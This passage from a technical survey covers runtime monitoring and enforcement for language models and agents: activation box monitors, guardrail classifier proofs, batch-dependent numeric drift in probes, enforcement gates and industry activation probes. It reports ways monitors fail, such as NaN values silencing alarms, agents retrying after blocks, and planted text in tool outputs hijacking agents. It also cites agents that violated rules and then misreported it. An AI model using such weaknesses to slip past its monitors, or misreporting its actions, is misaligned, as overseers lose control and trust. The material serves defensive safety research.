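Wu and colleagues added boxes for the network's mistakes. Their monitor accepts an input if its activations lie only in boxes from correct decisions, outputs "uncertain" if they also lie in a box from incorrect ones, and otherwise rejects it. Acceptance still means only that the activations resemble those from earlier correct decisions. If the two kinds of boxes overlap heavily, the designer can see that the monitored layer does not separate correct decisions from incorrect ones.

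Applied to a language model, any of these monitors would detect unfamiliar activations. It would still lack a way to determine which requests are harmful, because a harmless request may be unfamiliar and a harmful one may look familiar.

### Every reachable input

Testing cannot cover all inputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof has to deal with whole regions at once. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) does this for guardrail classifiers, which are separate language models that flag harmful text. The paper reverses the purpose of the box, using it to enclose the activations of known harmful texts, and aims to prove that the classifier flags every point inside.

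The last step of such a classifier has the same form as a linear probe, w · h + b, followed by a function that squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order. The lowest score in a box is therefore at one of its corners, and no search is necessary. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in dimension i, then

lowest score = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The toy probe has w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 0. For a harmful box with h₁ from 1.2 to 2.0 and h₂ from 0.2 to 1.0, the lowest score is 2.4 − 1.0 − 1 = 0.4, so the probe flags every point in the box. This guarantees against misses in the box, which the earlier box monitors did not do. If h₂ can go up to 1.6, the lowest score is −0.2, which is below the threshold, and the proof fails.

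Kezins and colleagues applied the method to toxicity classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The proof failed for every box they tried, and the classifiers did have a real weakness. Some of the toxic examples used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the threshold. Running the classifiers on those examples would have revealed this without any formal method. The failed proofs alone would not have shown a real weakness, because a box contains many points that no text produces.

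Even a successful proof would have covered only a minority of new toxic examples. The Llama classifier ranked test examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, but a box around 9,900 toxic examples contained only 23% of new ones. Using many smaller boxes raised this to 28% at most. Kezins and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the wide spread of the model's representations of harm.

The number of dimensions may explain a good part of it. A new example from the same source as the 9,900 has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside their range in any given dimension. With 4,096 independent dimensions, it would stay inside the box only about 44% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a box around 9,900 harmless activation vectors with as many dimensions would raise false alarms on more than half of new harmless requests.

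The method also begins at the classifier's last hidden vector and does not cover the transformer that computes it. Exact solvers are too slow for deep transformers, and faster approximations accumulate so much error across the layers that their bounds are useless. It is also unclear what set of texts a proof should cover. For images, a proof can cover all small changes to the pixels, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. According to Kezins and colleagues, nobody had previously verified that a guardrail classifier enforces the rules its developers gave it. Their proofs cover only the last layer, so the requirement remains unmet for language models.

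### The same numbers in service

A proof about activations applies to the numbers in the analysis, but the server that runs the model may compute slightly different ones. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s together first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions.

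*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect in September 2026 on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews, and varied the batch size and the number format (32-bit, or the less precise 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16). Khatri then compared each probe's verdicts on the same example in two runs.

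Between the two runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the last token of the prompt. Far more changed when they read text the model had generated, but almost all of these were where the runs had produced different text.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where the text matched | Where the text diverged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
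| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The text diverges because a tiny difference can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the model then continues from a different word. In bf16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token, 25% of the examples had different tokens. An operator who replays a run and compares the two to check Property D may therefore find a difference that comes from the batch size.

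Overall accuracy does not show most of these changes. It moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token, because the verdicts that became wrong and those that became right nearly cancelled out. The 2.76% is the relevant figure for an operator who wants to reproduce an alarm during an investigation.

How much the 12.9% counts against a monitor depends on the predicate. The probes in this study predicted a fact about the prompt, which was identical in both runs, so if the verdict changed, one of the two was wrong. A monitor for Property B evaluates the email the assistant actually wrote, so if two runs produce different emails, different verdicts may both be correct.

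A proof can allow for rounding by leaving a margin. If the server's vector h′ differs from the analysed vector h, the probe's score changes by at most ‖w‖ · ‖h′ − h‖, where the bars stand for the length of a vector. For the toy probe and h = (1.5, 0.5), a difference of 1% of h's length can change the score by at most 0.035. The score of 1.5 exceeds the threshold of 0 by more than this, but a score of 0.02 would have to count as "unknown". In bf16, changing the batch size moved the activations of the two larger models by a median of about 1%, but a proof would need the maximum.

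Rounding can also fail completely. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, produced values too large for fp16, and most of its recorded activations became "not a number", a code for an undefined result. In standard computer arithmetic, the test "is this greater than the threshold?" returns "no" for that code, so a simple monitor would raise no alarm whatever the model was doing. A gate has to block when it receives this code.

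Operators can reduce the problem by using software whose results do not depend on the batch, or by running the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions before probing it. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. Khatri notes that this result holds for one set of hardware and software, and that commercial services often use larger batches than the 4 to 16 requests in the study. Safety probes' verdicts may also change more easily than those in the study, because safety probes must work at low false-alarm rates, where more cases lie close to the threshold.

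### A verdict before the harm

A monitor that meets all the other requirements can still warn too late. In System 4 from Bollig, a monitor can be sound and catch every error, but its warning may come any length of time after the error, so an operator could not rely on it to prevent anything.

The timing of the evidence is a more serious limit than computing time. In experiments by Fayyazi and colleagues, probes became reliable only when the agent was about to act. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that the model needed for each token, but its classifier reads tokens in groups of five, so its verdict may come a few tokens late.

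For Property B, a monitor can examine the complete draft of the email before the assistant sends it. Property E is harder to enforce in a chat, where the user reads each word as the model produces it. The sentence "the invoice is paid" becomes an assertion only at its last word. The user sees that word before the monitor can give its verdict, unless the surrounding software holds the text back until then.

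## Blocking an action before it takes effect

The surrounding software has to act before the email is sent to prevent a violation of Property A (after the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing). Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, calls this runtime enforcement. It differs from runtime verification, which only reports violations, and from runtime adaptation, which is meant to limit the damage after a violation.

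*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent as a language model, a tool runner that carries out actions such as sending an email, and a runtime that connects the two. The model only writes text. The runtime looks for a tool call in that text, passes it to the tool runner, and adds the tool's output to the model's context for the next turn. A gate belongs in the runtime, just before the call reaches the tool runner, because the call is then complete but has not yet changed anything outside the agent.

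### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and terminates the program when it is about to break the policy. Firewalls work this way, and so do most of the access checks in an operating system. Such a mechanism has three limitations:

- It observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. This rules out Property D, which compares runs.
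- It does not know the future. If a prefix is unacceptable as it stands, the mechanism has to reject it even if later steps could repair it, because the program might stop there.
- It can only reject a run after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, because every run that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can make compliant. Schneider concludes that a mechanism of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

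Not every safety property can be enforced by blocking actions, because the mechanism must also be able to prevent the event that completes the violation. For example, suppose C(k) requires a confirmation within k steps of every payment, and confirmations are emails. If the user revokes access right after a payment, Property A forbids the email that C(k) requires. The two rules together form a safety property, but the revocation completes the violation, and no gate can stop the user from revoking access. Property A alone avoids this problem because every violation of it ends with a send, which a gate can block. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

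Schneider's result also implies that several such monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a developer can write one monitor per rule. It also implies that blocking too much never violates a safety property, so a monitor can enforce a stricter rule in place of one it cannot check. For example, a ban on all disclosures after the assistant reads anything private would prevent the scheduling leak that Pandey and colleagues describe, but it would also stop many harmless replies.

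### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can do more than stop the program. Their edit automata can also suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. These powers are enough to enforce Property C (every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation), which is not a safety property. The monitor holds back each payment until the program attempts a confirmation, then carries out both.

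| Step | The program attempts | The monitor carries out | Payments on hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | to pay invoice 1 | nothing | invoice 1 |
| 2 | to read an email | the reading | invoice 1 |
| 3 | to send a confirmation | the payment, then the confirmation | none |
| 4 | to pay invoice 2 | nothing | invoice 2 |

If the program never attempts another confirmation, invoice 2 stays unpaid. The run still satisfies Property C, because the only payment that took effect has its confirmation.

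Edit automata can enforce any reasonable infinite renewal property, which is one where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes would be acceptable as finished runs. Property C qualifies because, in a run that satisfies it, either the payments stop with none left unconfirmed, or confirmations continue and each one leaves no payment pending. If a run violates the property, some payment stays unconfirmed in every later prefix.

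The method relies on the program continuing to run while its action is on hold, but an AI agent's next turn depends on the output of its last tool call, and a payment on hold has no output. The runtime could return a fake receipt, but then the agent might tell the user that the money has left the account when it has not. If the runtime reports the payment as pending, the agent has no reason to write the confirmation that would release it.

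### Sound and transparent gates

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, develops the theory for agents whose actions are irreversible. The agent proposes an action, and the gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. The committed trace contains only the actions that took effect. A gate is

- sound if no prefix of the committed trace is ever bad, whatever the agent proposes,
- transparent if every proposed action passes unchanged whenever the proposed run satisfies the policy.

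A gate that blocks everything is sound, and one that allows everything is transparent. Ray's first theorem determines which policies have a gate that is both. In its general form, it states that a policy that permits at least one run has such a gate exactly when

1. the policy is a safety property, and
2. a program can decide, for any finite trace, whether a violation has already occurred.

Ray calls a prefix "good" if it contains no violation yet. The theory of monitorability uses a stronger definition, in which every continuation of a good prefix satisfies the property. We call Ray's good prefixes "clean".

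If a policy meets both conditions, the gate is easy to build. It adds each proposed action to the committed trace and blocks the action if the result is no longer clean. The gate is sound because the committed trace stays clean. It is transparent because every prefix of a compliant run is clean, so the gate blocks nothing in that run.

The policy must be a safety property because otherwise some run x would violate it without having a bad prefix. Every prefix of x would then also begin some compliant run. A transparent gate has to allow the actions in each prefix when they occur in a compliant run, and because the history is the same, it also allows them in x. The gate therefore lets all of x through. Ray shows that making random decisions or substituting actions does not solve this problem.

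A more specific version of the theorem covers gates that have finitely many states plus some stored data and counters. Suppose a rule limits payments to €1,000 per recipient per day. The gate keeps one counter for each recipient and day. If the assistant has paid a supplier €600 and €300 today, the gate blocks a further €200 but would allow €100. Ray also proves that an algorithm can check whether a rule of this kind, such as a spending cap or Property A, could ever block anything. No algorithm can do this in general for a richer rule language with two counters that can also count down and be tested for zero.

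### Properties A and C at the gate

For Property A, the gate needs only two states.

| State | Event | Decision | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| open | send | allow | open |
| open | revocation by the user | none needed | closed |
| closed | send | block | closed |
| open or closed | anything else | allow | unchanged |

Schneider's paper has an automaton of the same shape for the policy that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor that only detected violations of Property A needed a third state, "broken", but the gate does not, because it blocks the step that would lead there. In the example from the first section, the gate allows the reply at step 2 and blocks the one at step 5.

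This guarantee holds for every user, model and attacker, as long as the revocation reaches the gate in time and "send" covers every way for information to leave. If the developer has listed only emails as sends, but the assistant can also share a folder or put text in a calendar invitation, the gate is sound for the rule as written but information can still leave by those other routes.

No gate can be both sound and transparent for Property C if payments are irreversible. When the assistant proposes a payment, a transparent gate has to allow it if the assistant will later confirm it, because that run complies. But if the assistant never confirms the payment, the run violates Property C and the gate cannot reverse the payment. The two runs are identical when the gate has to allow or block the payment. Activations cannot fully solve this problem, because a later event, such as a crash, can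 still prevent the confirmation.

The developer can instead change the requirement to "no payment without an earlier approval", which is a safety property that a gate can enforce. The developer could also combine payment and confirmation into a single tool, so that the assistant cannot do one without the other.

Property B (no confidential text goes to an unapproved recipient) is a safety property, so Ray's theorem applies if the gate receives correct classifications of both the text and the recipient. If a probe classifies the text, the gate lets a violation through whenever the probe misclassifies confidential text as non-confidential. When classifications can be wrong, Ray can bound only the average rate of unsafe runs, and an attacker can weaken that bound.

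### Rules over messages and tool calls

*CaMeLoT* (2026) lists TemporalGuard among several existing tools that enforce written rules on agents. TemporalGuard's formulas concern only the past, so each one is either true or false at any given step. A rule that such a formula must always hold is a safety property, because the first failure violates the rule permanently. The restriction to the past keeps developers from writing rules like Property C, which no gate could enforce.

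AgentSpec and Progent check an agent's tool calls against rules that a developer writes in a dedicated language. Progent's rules can also restrict a call's arguments, such as the amount of a payment. Ray classifies both as gates covered by the first theorem, so if the predicates are correct, they enforce their rules exactly.

Kekatos and colleagues point out that deployed rules mostly check one call or one prompt at a time, while an instruction planted in an email can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of calls that are each ordinary on their own. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a salary list and to email a supplier, but not to email the supplier after reading the list. To block that email, the gate needs a record of the earlier call.

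The guarantee also depends on where the predicates come from. Ferrando demonstrates a gate on an agent that responds to computer incidents. The gate guards six operations, including collecting diagnostics, creating a checkpoint and making a destructive repair. The application checks approvals and classifies content, and the model supplies none of the facts that the safety rules depend on. If the gate relied on the model's own statement that it had approval, a false statement could open it. The demonstration consists of four runs with a small model, which Ferrando presents as an illustration, not a measure of effectiveness.

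Even with correct predicates, rules stop only the harms their writers anticipated. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) proves that if each rule matches one pattern of attack, n rules can catch at most the share of attacks that follow the n most common patterns. The same small set of rules caught most attacks on some models and very few on others, where the attacks took many different forms. The bound assumes one pattern per rule, but a broad rule such as Property A can cover many patterns because it blocks every send after a revocation, whatever led up to it.

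### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

The tools above block an action only when it would break a rule. ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is designed to intervene earlier. Experts first choose the predicates that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". The system then records runs of the agent and estimates how often it moves from one combination of true and false predicates to another. These combinations are the states of a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. During a new run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

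Suppose a robot in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off with probability 0.5 at each step, leaves the room with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays. Once it has left, it returns or stays away too long with equal probability. Let s be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen, counting a stove that is off as permanently safe. From outside, the probability is 0.5s, so

s = 0.5 + 0.4s + 0.1 · 0.5s,

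which gives s ≈ 0.91 in the kitchen and 0.45 outside. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor intervenes when the robot leaves. With a threshold of 0.95, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, and the robot can never cook.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the mode, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

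| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour, largely because it stopped the agent from doing most of its work. A warning let the agent do more of its work, but it could also ignore the warning.

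ProbGuard formally guarantees that, if the developer collects enough runs, the estimated chance of staying safe is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the strong form of the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task, so the guarantee does not apply to their results, which are still evidence that the method can be useful. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen predicates capture everything relevant about the past. If the robot behaves differently after an interruption and no predicate records interruptions, more data will not correct the estimate.

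Even a perfect estimate would not make this a sound and transparent gate. Any threshold below 1 lets some runs continue that may end in a violation, and intervening at any probability above 0 stops some runs that would have stayed safe.

### A probe in the gate

A probe can supply the predicate that written rules lack. Fayyazi and colleagues put their probe for unauthorised actions into a gate and tested it on CAPE-Bench. The probe reads the activations after the agent writes its reasoning and before it writes the tool call. If the score exceeds the threshold, the software discards the turn and has the model write it again with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at five layers.

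Fayyazi and colleagues found the vector by having the model continue several times from the same point. They averaged the activations separately for continuations that violated the rule and those that did not, then took the difference between the two averages. Because both groups share the same task and context, the difference mostly reflects the agent's choice.

Steering every turn would not need a probe, but it interfered with legitimate work on two of the four models. For Gemma-4, the share of authorised turns that made progress fell from 89% to 58.5%. With steering only on the turns the probe flagged, that share was 81.5%, and violations at that turn fell from 41% to 5.5%.

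That figure greatly overstates the benefit. When Fayyazi and colleagues let the Gemma-4 runs continue for six more turns, 70% of the prevented violations happened after all. The steering affected only one turn, and the next turn began from a context that still favoured the violation. They therefore tested two policies that check every action:

- "Gate every action" steers each turn that the probe flags.
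- "Gate, then ask" steers the first flagged turn of a run. For every later flag, the software asks an approver about the proposed action before carrying it out.

The table gives the share of unauthorised runs with a violation, without and with each policy, and the share of authorised tasks completed.

| Model | Violations, gate every action | Violations, gate then ask | Authorised tasks completed, gate then ask |
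| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4 | 68% → 15% | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 5% | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% |
| Muse | 38% → 17% | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 77% → 63% | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% |

The effect is large for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8 but small for gpt-oss, where most violations still got through. The starting rates are high because each unauthorised run restarted just before a call that had violated the rule in an earlier run. In ordinary runs, Gemma-4 violated the rule in 13% of cases after reading the deciding fact.

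The results also depend on the approver, a simulated person who applied each task's permission rule and so had access to the correct answer. In Gemma-4's unauthorised runs, this approver refused 29 of 51 requests. A real approver would make mistakes. Fayyazi and colleagues also tried a language model as approver, which read only the transcript and could pass unclear cases to a person. It kept the full benefit while passing 25% of requests to the person, but they tested it on recorded requests, not in live runs.

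This gate would not be sound in Ray's sense even if the probe missed nothing. A substituted action is safe only if it keeps the trace free of violations, and the software carries out the rewritten turn without checking it again. A second check would fix this problem, but not the probe's misses.

At the moment of decision, a gate that used a language model to read the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations as the probe's gate at the same false-alarm rate, but it took 33 seconds per call, while the probe's gate took less than 0.1 seconds. The probe is fast enough to check every action, so an operator can use slower checks only for the actions it flags.

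Preventing violations also reduced false reports about them, which is relevant to Property E (the assistant never asserts what it internally represents as false). Across Gemma-4, gpt-oss and Qwen3.8, the share of runs in which the agent violated the rule and then misreported it fell from 9.6% to 1.1% under "gate, then ask".

The probe responds to whether the agent treats an action as unauthorised, which can differ from whether it is. Fayyazi and colleagues found this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in tool outputs to make an agent act for an attacker. When the planted text carried the user's name, the agents treated it as a genuine request, and the probe did not flag the resulting actions. After the researchers refitted the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the gate reduced the attack success rate on 68 other tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss,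 with little effect on legitimate work.

### How blocking changes the run

An agent usually learns that the gate has blocked its action, because the refusal becomes part of its context. It may then give up, ask for permission or try another way. Testing on unblocked runs cannot show which of these it will do, because the agent never receives a refusal during those runs.

Suppose a gate catches 90% of violating actions in recorded runs. If the agent attempts a violation once, it has a 10% chance of getting through. If the agent tries again after each refusal, for up to three attempts, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that a violation gets through rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

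Ray proves that unblocked runs are not enough to answer the question in general. Consider two agents that each start by proposing an action with a 20% probability of being a violation. If the gate allows this action, neither agent attempts a violation afterwards. If the gate blocks it, the first agent stops, while the second makes another proposal, which has a 50% probability of being a violation. Suppose the monitor gives every proposal the same score. The agents' unblocked runs and scores then look identical, so no analysis of them can tell the agents apart. To prevent every violation, the gate has to block every proposal, which means blocking an average of 0.8 harmless actions per run with the first agent and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 with the second.

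Ray therefore reran a 7-billion-parameter agent with a gate in place, using 949 AgentDojo episodes in each condition. A language model scored every proposed tool call for risk, and the gate blocked calls that scored at or above a threshold. The scoring model read text instead of activations, but an agent can react to a refusal the same way whatever caused it.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | User tasks completed |
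| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The fall in successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% is statistically significant, but the gate achieved it by blocking most of the agent's calls. If each attack depended on one call passing the gate and the agent never retried, blocking 78% of calls at random would reduce successful attacks to about 1%. No attack succeeded in the 560 office-work episodes even without a gate, yet the 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 85% of the calls, and completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge had a higher threshold and blocked far fewer calls, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the whole benchmark.

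In a second experiment, Ray compared 389 pairs of episodes with the same task and attack, one with the gate and one without. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those 5 to the gate blocking one action, which led the agent into a different attack. Some may instead be random variation, since the same 389 episodes without a gate produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second. The violations that recurred on CAPE-Bench are stronger evidence that agents persist after an intervention, because reruns of Gemma-4 there reproduced every step exactly.

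If blocking a proposal affects what the agent does next, a gate can do better by keeping a record of its past blocks. Ray calculates this for a small model in which the agent makes a second proposal after a block. The second proposal always receives the same low score, but it has a 60% chance of being a violation if the blocked proposal scored high and a 2% chance if it scored low. With unsafe runs limited to 5%, the best gate with full memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best gate with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14. "Gate, then ask" has a simple form of this memory, since it sends every flag after the first in a run to the approver.

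## Probes and circuit breakers in practice

The gates tested on CAPE-Bench read the agent's activations once per turn, just before the tool call. Companies that monitor live traffic usually want a score for every token, because harm can begin anywhere in a conversation, and some conversations run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Several companies published designs for such probes in 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its model Beam. Kramár and colleagues developed the Gemini probes at Google DeepMind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's system for its Claude models.

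| | Iris | Gemini probe | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks for | cyberattacks | cyberattacks | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Text it scores | requests and replies | requests only | requests and replies |
| Layers it reads | one | one | all |
| How it combines tokens | recurrent memory | highest average over ten tokens | moving average |
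| What one label covers | a chunk of a conversation | a whole prompt | a whole exchange |

### Features and pooling

Each design first processes the activations at a single token. Anthropic's probe is linear, like the toy probe with w = (2, −1), but its vector h joins the activations of all the model's layers end to end. It missed more attacks when it read fewer layers. Iris reads the 5,120 numbers that enter one layer near the middle of Beam, and a small neural network compresses them into 64 features. The Gemini probe also passes one layer's activations through a small network.

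Linear probes take very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

The harder design choice is pooling, the way a probe combines the scores of many tokens into one. Suppose a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 20 tokens. Each of those 20 tokens scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The average over the prompt is −0.9988, so a probe that averages misses the request. A probe that takes the highest score catches it, but also flags any harmless prompt in which even one token scores above 0. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0, this probe flags about 10% of harmless prompts of this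 length.

Averaging the scores over ten consecutive tokens and then taking the highest average avoids both problems in this example. The average reaches 5 inside the harmful request, while ten scores with one stray 5 and nine −1s average only −0.4.

Kramár and colleagues measured the same trade-off on very long prompts. They inserted harmful requests into collections of computer code and built harmless prompts in a similar way. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. "Attention" in the table is a weighted average in which the probe learns each token's weight.

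| Pooling | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| highest token score | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| highest attention average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| attention over the whole prompt, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention over the whole prompt fails for nearly the same reason as the plain average. Each harmless token gets a small weight, but in a long prompt their combined weight can exceed that of the harmful request. Training on long prompts corrected this but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The ten-token design, which Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments, performed nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

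Anthropic's probe averages the scores of the last 16 tokens during training. In operation it uses an exponential moving average,

new average = a · latest score + (1 − a) · old average,

with a between 0 and 1, because the server then has to store only one number per conversation. The probe in service therefore weights tokens a little differently from the one that Anthropic trained.

Iris has a learned memory, a recurrent network called minGRU. Its memory is a list of 128 numbers that starts at zero and changes with every token:

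mₜ = (1 − zₜ) · mₜ₋₁ + zₜ · cₜ.

Here mₜ is one entry of the memory after token t, cₜ is a proposed new value, and zₜ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value to replace. Iris computes both zₜ and cₜ from the current token's features. Suppose an entry rose to 0.8 when the user asked for help breaking into a server. If zₜ is near 0 for the following tokens, the entry stays near 0.8, and the probe can take the earlier request into account when it scores a later command.

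The memory helped Iris find where the harm was, even though Beam's activations already carry some of this context. Alfano and colleagues compared probes by a partial AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10% and is again 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. On individual chunks, Iris scored 0.884, a probe without memory 0.835, and one with attention pooling 0.786. On whole conversations the three were much closer, at 0.950, 0.939 and 0.930. The advantage also depended on the amount of training data, and with 10,000 chunks the probe without memory did about as well as Iris.

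### Training on labels for whole passages

A probe that scores every token would ideally learn from a label for every token, but labels usually cover a longer passage. This causes a problem when a passage labelled harmful begins harmlessly. Suppose two conversations open with the same ten sentences about laboratory safety, and the user then asks for a nerve agent in only one of them. That conversation is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless", so ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

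Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a weighted loss. Let sₜ be the smoothed score at token t, y the label of the exchange, and ℓ(sₜ, y) the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The loss is

L = Σ wₜ · ℓ(sₜ, y), with wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ/τ).

The weights favour the tokens with the highest scores. The temperature τ determines how strongly, and Anthropic set it to 1.

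Suppose three tokens score −2, 0 and 2, which gives them weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.23, because the low score on the first token hardly counts. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 1.93, nearly all of it from the third token. The loss therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for treating the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless one. This matches how the monitor is used in deployment, where one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

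Iris uses nearly the same loss, but computes it separately for each chunk, a stretch of conversation that contains one request, action or explanation. To test the effect of chunk labels, Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one on chunk labels and the other on a single label per conversation. In one pair, the probe trained on chunk labels was better at locating harmful requests, with a partial AUROC of 0.900 against 0.641. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at recognising whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

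One test conversation shows why locating harm is useful. The user asked the assistant to overwrite a database file with random bytes so that nobody could recover it, and presented this as routine work after a billing system was retired. Iris flagged the request, then the assistant's reasoning and command. Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor, flagged none of these at the same setting.

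### Who supplies the labels

A language model labels the conversations used to train and evaluate Iris. It divides each conversation into chunks and answers a fixed series of questions about Reflection AI's cybersecurity policy for each chunk. When an answer is uncertain, the model works through more specific questions or follows both possible answers. A chunk gets a label only if all the remaining possible outcomes agree. Unlabelled chunks do not count in training or evaluation, so the published detection rates cover only cases clear enough for the model to label.

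Anthropic trained its probe on the probability of harm that another classifier assigned to each exchange. That classifier was a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had trained to apply its written rules on weapons. Google relied more on people, with cybersecurity experts selecting and labelling the short attack prompts and the short harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Other data was synthetic, and Google's researchers assumed that ordinary coding and chat traffic was harmless.

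A company could train a probe for Property B (no confidential text goes to an unapproved recipient) in any of these ways. The probe would learn to reproduce the judge's labels of what is confidential. If the judge never flags a salary written as a percentage of the director's, the probe will probably miss it too, and a test set labelled by the same judge would count the miss as correct.

Alfano and colleagues read chunks that Iris had flagged but their judge had labelled harmless, and many seemed to contain real harm. The probe had not copied the judge's mistake in these cases, but the test counted its alarms as false. They left the labels and the published rates unchanged.

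### Where the threshold comes from

Iris has two thresholds, one for the user's requests and one for the assistant's work, because harmless requests and harmless work receive different scores. Alfano and colleagues fixed the gap between the thresholds, then moved both together until at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set triggered any alarm. They then applied the probe to new conversations without changing the thresholds.

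| Source of the conversations | Harmful ones detected | Harmless ones flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all test conversations | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Reflection AI's synthetic attacks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan, a security testing company | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| SWE-chat, harmless coding sessions | | 0.56% |

On test data with the same mix of sources as the validation set, the false-alarm rate was close to the 5% target. Rates for individual sources ranged from 0.56% to 19.3%. The highest, for Gray Swan, is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but the rates vary enough to matter even without it. An operator whose users mostly write ordinary software could expect a rate far below 5%, while one who serves security professionals could easily see a rate above it.

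Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on several validation sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The first weight is large because attacks are rare among real requests. With the same kind of weighting on the test sets, the selected probe's error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to detect attacks. An operator would not observe these error rates in practice, because the weights reflect a preference between errors, not how often each kind of request occurs.

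### Cascades

A cascade uses the probe as a first stage and passes suspicious cases to a larger, slower classifier. In Anthropic's version, the probe reads every exchange while Claude writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines both scores:

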